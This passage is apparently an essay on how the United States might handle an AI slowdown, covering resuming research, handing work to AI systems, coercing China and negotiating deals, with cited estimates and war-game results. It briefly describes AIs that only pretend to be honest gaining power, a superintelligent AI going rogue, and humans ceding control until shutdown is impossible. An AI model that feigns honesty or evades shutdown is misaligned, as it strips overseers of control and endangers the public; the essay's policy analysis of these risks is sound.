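**Resuming.** If nothing else has been arranged, American labs resume work at least as fast as China's. They will know more about alignment but also have more chips. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. If that continued through a two-year slowdown, capacity would grow about elevenfold. By the square-root rule, research would run more than three times as fast, so an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year could take less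 than four months.

*AI 2040* deals with this problem by having each country agree that its rival can destroy any data centres it builds after the deal. A country slowing down alone has no such arrangement. It could keep limiting research compute after losing its lead, but it would have to loosen the limit whenever China sped up. Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay to be too short to prevent a takeover, so resuming at full speed would probably just delay most of the original risk by a year.

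The government could instead hand the research over to AI systems, and then more and more of the economy and the armed forces, because people would be too slow to compete. This could go well if the slowdown had produced honest AIs, but if they were only pretending to be honest, the government would have given them the power it feared they would take.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, asks whether the labs' plans amount to letting AIs take charge for good reasons. He writes that the labs know people do not want this but have no better solution. Not building superintelligent AI is the only alternative he knows of that is not at least as bad.

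A deal does not avoid a handover either. *AI 2040* ends with people giving so much control to AI that they could no longer shut it all down. But they do so after a decade of research, with AIs whose values are public and with power spread across many companies and countries. A government that had used up a six-month lead would have to make the same decision by a date that depended on how fast Chinese labs were progressing.

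**Coercing.** America could try to gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to impose its will on every other country, and use it to stop them from building dangerous AI. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, in which the company would race to build the most capable AI it can control, pause for alignment research, then finish the intelligence explosion and gamble on one decisive act. CA23 thinks this plan is deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month.

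A government would have a longer lead, but it could not spend all of that time on safety if it also wanted to overpower China. If it needed four months of a six-month lead to build the advantage this required, only two would remain for alignment research. China might also attack once it realised what America was doing. Marsh adds that handing control to AI early could make the advantage much easier to build, which would tempt a government in a hurry to trust AIs it had not finished checking.

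A late deal would be harder to reach as well as harder to verify. Marsh expects both countries to bargain with more at stake and less reliable information, and China would have less reason to agree once it had caught up.

AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games. Kokotajlo says that players representing America and China have often agreed to a global shutdown, but usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. Games with invited players are weak evidence of what governments would do, but these suggest that leaders may wait for a disaster before they negotiate seriously.

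America could make an early deal easier by starting with a small one. Marsh suggests that the two countries first agree to share information about their AI progress and verify each other's large data centres, without limiting anyone's research. He also suggests that the government develop equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. This equipment could help enforce a limit on American labs, so it would be useful even if China never signed a deal.
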